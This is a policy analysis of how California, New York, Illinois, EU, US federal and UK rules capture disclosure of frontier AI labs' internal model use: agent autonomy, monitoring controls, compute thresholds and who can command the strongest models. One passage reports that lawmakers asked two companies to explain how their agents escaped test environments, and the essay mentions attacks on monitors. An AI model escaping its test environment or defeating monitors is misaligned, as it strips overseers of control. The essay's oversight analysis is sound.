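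A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a covered model in New York. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%, so most listed companies would have nobody to name. This ownership disclosure is the only part of either state law that deals directly with who holds power over a company, but it doesn't require the company to identify the people who can use its strongest internal model or change the model's instructions.

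The RAISE Act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A model used only on Californian servers by Californian staff might fall outside it. California's whistleblower protections don't cover employees in New York, and Kwon and Casper point out that the RAISE Act has none of its own.

New York's greatest advantage may be that its office can write more detailed rules. The act lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would make AI safer or more transparent. It could ask every developer how long its models work unsupervised, what share of pipeline changes experts review, and how many people have access to its strongest model. These figures would cover autonomy, controls and part of the question about concentration. The governor has said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler,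 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

It is unclear whether the office can do all this, because it got its first full-time employee only in September 2026. Developers will pay its running costs, which should help it grow. The attorney general has since set up a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

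### Illinois's SB 315

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315 as the next state law to start in 2027. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

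Audits address the biggest weakness of the other two laws, which is that officials read a company's own summary and have no routine way to check it. An auditor could find out whether a monitor really covers every agent, or whether experts really review the changes they approve. The audits should provide more information about controls than anything California or New York receives. They would show how much autonomy agents have only if auditors looked at what agents may do without approval. If auditors checked only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with a vague framework would pass easily. Auditors would probably not examine concentration of power unless the company had made commitments in its framework about who can use the models.

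### Models below the computing threshold

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer.

Both laws count later training as well as the original run:

computing that counts = original training run + later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes

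The laws count pre-training and later training together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws cover the model. If later training uses only 2 × 10^25, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model isn't covered. But the definitions don't mention computing used for experiments or for another model that produced the training data. A company could therefore use a very large model to train a much smaller one, and only the larger one would clearly be covered.

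If Kaplan's figures include all the later training, both laws' main duties don't apply to the models below the threshold. Anthropic would still be covered if it has trained, or begun to train, at least one larger model, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that it has. But the duties concern a developer's *frontier models*, so the company's framework needn't apply to a smaller model, its quarterly summaries needn't mention the model's internal use, and it needn't report an incident the model causes. A company that had never begun to train a model above the threshold would have no duties under either law, whatever its revenue.

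California's law has two small exceptions. Its whistleblower section covers models of any size if the employer is a frontier developer. The law also encourages, but does not require, companies to report incidents involving smaller models.

Kaplan was describing released models, so Anthropic's largest internal models may well be above the threshold. But a company might prefer a smaller model for most of its research because it can run more copies on the same chips. If thousands of agents based on that model edited the training pipeline, the state might hear only about a larger model that few employees used.

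The problem should get worse as research speeds up. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by 60% in a year, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would take 8 × 10^25 a year later, which is below the threshold. Companies may also train larger models, which would keep some of them above it. But the better AI becomes at finding efficient training methods, the more capable a model can be before these laws apply to it.

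Officials also can't easily measure a model's training computation from outside. Kaplan said public estimates for Claude had typically been too high, so an outsider would probably have assumed that the laws covered some models they don't cover.

Under California's law, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to change the law to adopt them. In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether people outside a company could verify that a definition applies. It agreed to review public comments only if they arrived before June 2026, six months before Kaplan's statement, though it must also assess recent evidence. In New York, the safety office can recommend changes in its yearly reports from 2028.

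A lower threshold would help for a while. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, so the 9 × 10^25 model in the example would be included. A more lasting solution would use revenue and computing only to decide which companies have duties. Those companies would then report on every model that does privileged tasks, such as editing the training pipeline, however little computing it took to train. This would follow the definition of internal deployment that Charnock and colleagues use, and companies would gain nothing by keeping a model just under a computing threshold.

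### The EU's rules and the dispute about internal use

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision requiring model reports to describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Neither California nor New York has an equally direct requirement to report AI's part in building AI.

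A detailed answer would reveal which research tasks the model does and perhaps how much freedom it has. But the code doesn't specify how detailed the answer must be, and "coding and evaluation" might be enough. According to Kwon and Casper, companies owe the full report when they place a model on the market. For systems they use only internally, the main document is a general safety and security framework. The AI Office could therefore learn much about a company's controls but might not learn how a particular model had worked inside the company until that model was on the market. The question about use doesn't cover who directs the model, so the answer would reveal little about concentration.

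It is an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to purely internal models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that it usually does. The act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, including, in some cases, for their own use. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. For example, OpenAI could have duties under the act if its staff in Dublin used an unreleased coding agent, or used output that the agent produced in California.

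Three parts of the act support the opposite view:

- **Models and systems.** The act's general-purpose rules apply to companies that place *models* on the market, while the phrase "putting into service" applies to *systems*, which combine a model with other software. A company could argue that it had never placed an internal model on the market. Apollo Research answers that a useful internal model is almost always part of a system, and that Recital 97, one of the act's explanatory notes, treats such a model as placed on the market.
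- **Scientific research.** Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research considers this exception narrow, because the act treats product-oriented research differently and a model that helps build the next commercial model is doing product-oriented research. It accepts that the European Commission might read the exception more broadly.
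- **Work before deployment.** Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. In Apollo Research's reading, internal deployment ends this exemption just as a public release would. A company could reply that using a model to develop its successor is itself development.

Recital 97 supports Apollo Research less than this suggests, because it also states that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It adds, however, that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

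On balance, Apollo Research has the better argument where staff in Europe use the most capable models. A research agent that debugs a commercial model's training run is hard to describe as serving science alone, and the last part of the recital favours including it. The argument is weaker for an American company that keeps an internal model and all its output in the United States. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, such a company can believe in good faith that it has no obligations to the EU before releasing the model.

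### What Washington has done and could do

The US government's main arrangement with AI companies also centres on release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before they are released. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework is less voluntary than it sounds, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

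Early access helps officials find out what a model can do, but not what it has been doing inside the company. Thirty days' early access to GPT-4 would have started only after five months of possible internal use. Officials wouldn't get access to a model that the company never meant to release. Early access might reveal weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but it has no evident way to reveal how much autonomy the company has given the model or who inside the company can use it.

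A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, addresses these questions much more directly. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The group published it in October 2026, while a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was working out how the government should deal with AI developers. Such a rule could reveal autonomy if companies had to report what the models may do without approval, as well as what share of the work they do. It would reveal something about controls if companies had to describe how people check that work. Companies would have to answer separate questions about access and logging to reveal concentration.

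Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published that month, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Officials would need good evidence about the model to do this, which makes early reporting on internal use more important.

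The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress removed the state requirements on internal use without replacing them, outsiders would know less about controls than they do now, even if the bill made releases safer. A federal law that kept quarterly reports and required them in every state would be an improvement, since companies would have one schedule and New York's geographic limit wouldn't matter.

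Congress and federal agencies can also demand information without a new reporting law. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 House Democrats signed letters in August 2026 asking the two companies to explain how their agents had escaped test environments. A company can answer a letter vaguely, but a formal demand is harder to avoid. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had sent such demands to Anthropic's executives.

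The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and wants Congress to see METR's full assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, along with whatever else the company and Dario Amodei know. With a subpoena, Congress could obtain the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

Of all these options, a subpoena could reveal the most, and it is the only one that would clearly cover autonomy, controls and concentration together. A committee could ask for the permission lists of Anthropic's agents, the results of attacks on its monitors, and the names of everyone who can use its strongest model. But the answers would cover only one company and could be out of date within months. Committee members also have political reasons to leak embarrassing details, and few of them have staff who could interpret a monitoring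 test. Singling out Anthropic would also be somewhat unfair, since Congress would know to ask for the missing evidence only because Anthropic had given METR access. A committee that sent the same questions to every frontier developer would learn more and would be less likely to discourage the next company from cooperating.

### The UK's position

The UK's AI Security Institute published its technical primer on 30 November 2026, the same day the prime minister gave a speech on AI. The institute prefers voluntary best practice to requirements, and it has the technical staff that New York's office still lacks.

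This approach can reveal a lot about controls at companies that cooperate. It could also reveal how much autonomy internal agents have, if the agreed practice included telling the institute what they may do without approval. Because the institute is mainly concerned with whether safety testing keeps pace, it is less likely to ask who commands the models. If a company refused to answer, the institute could not compel it through best practice alone.
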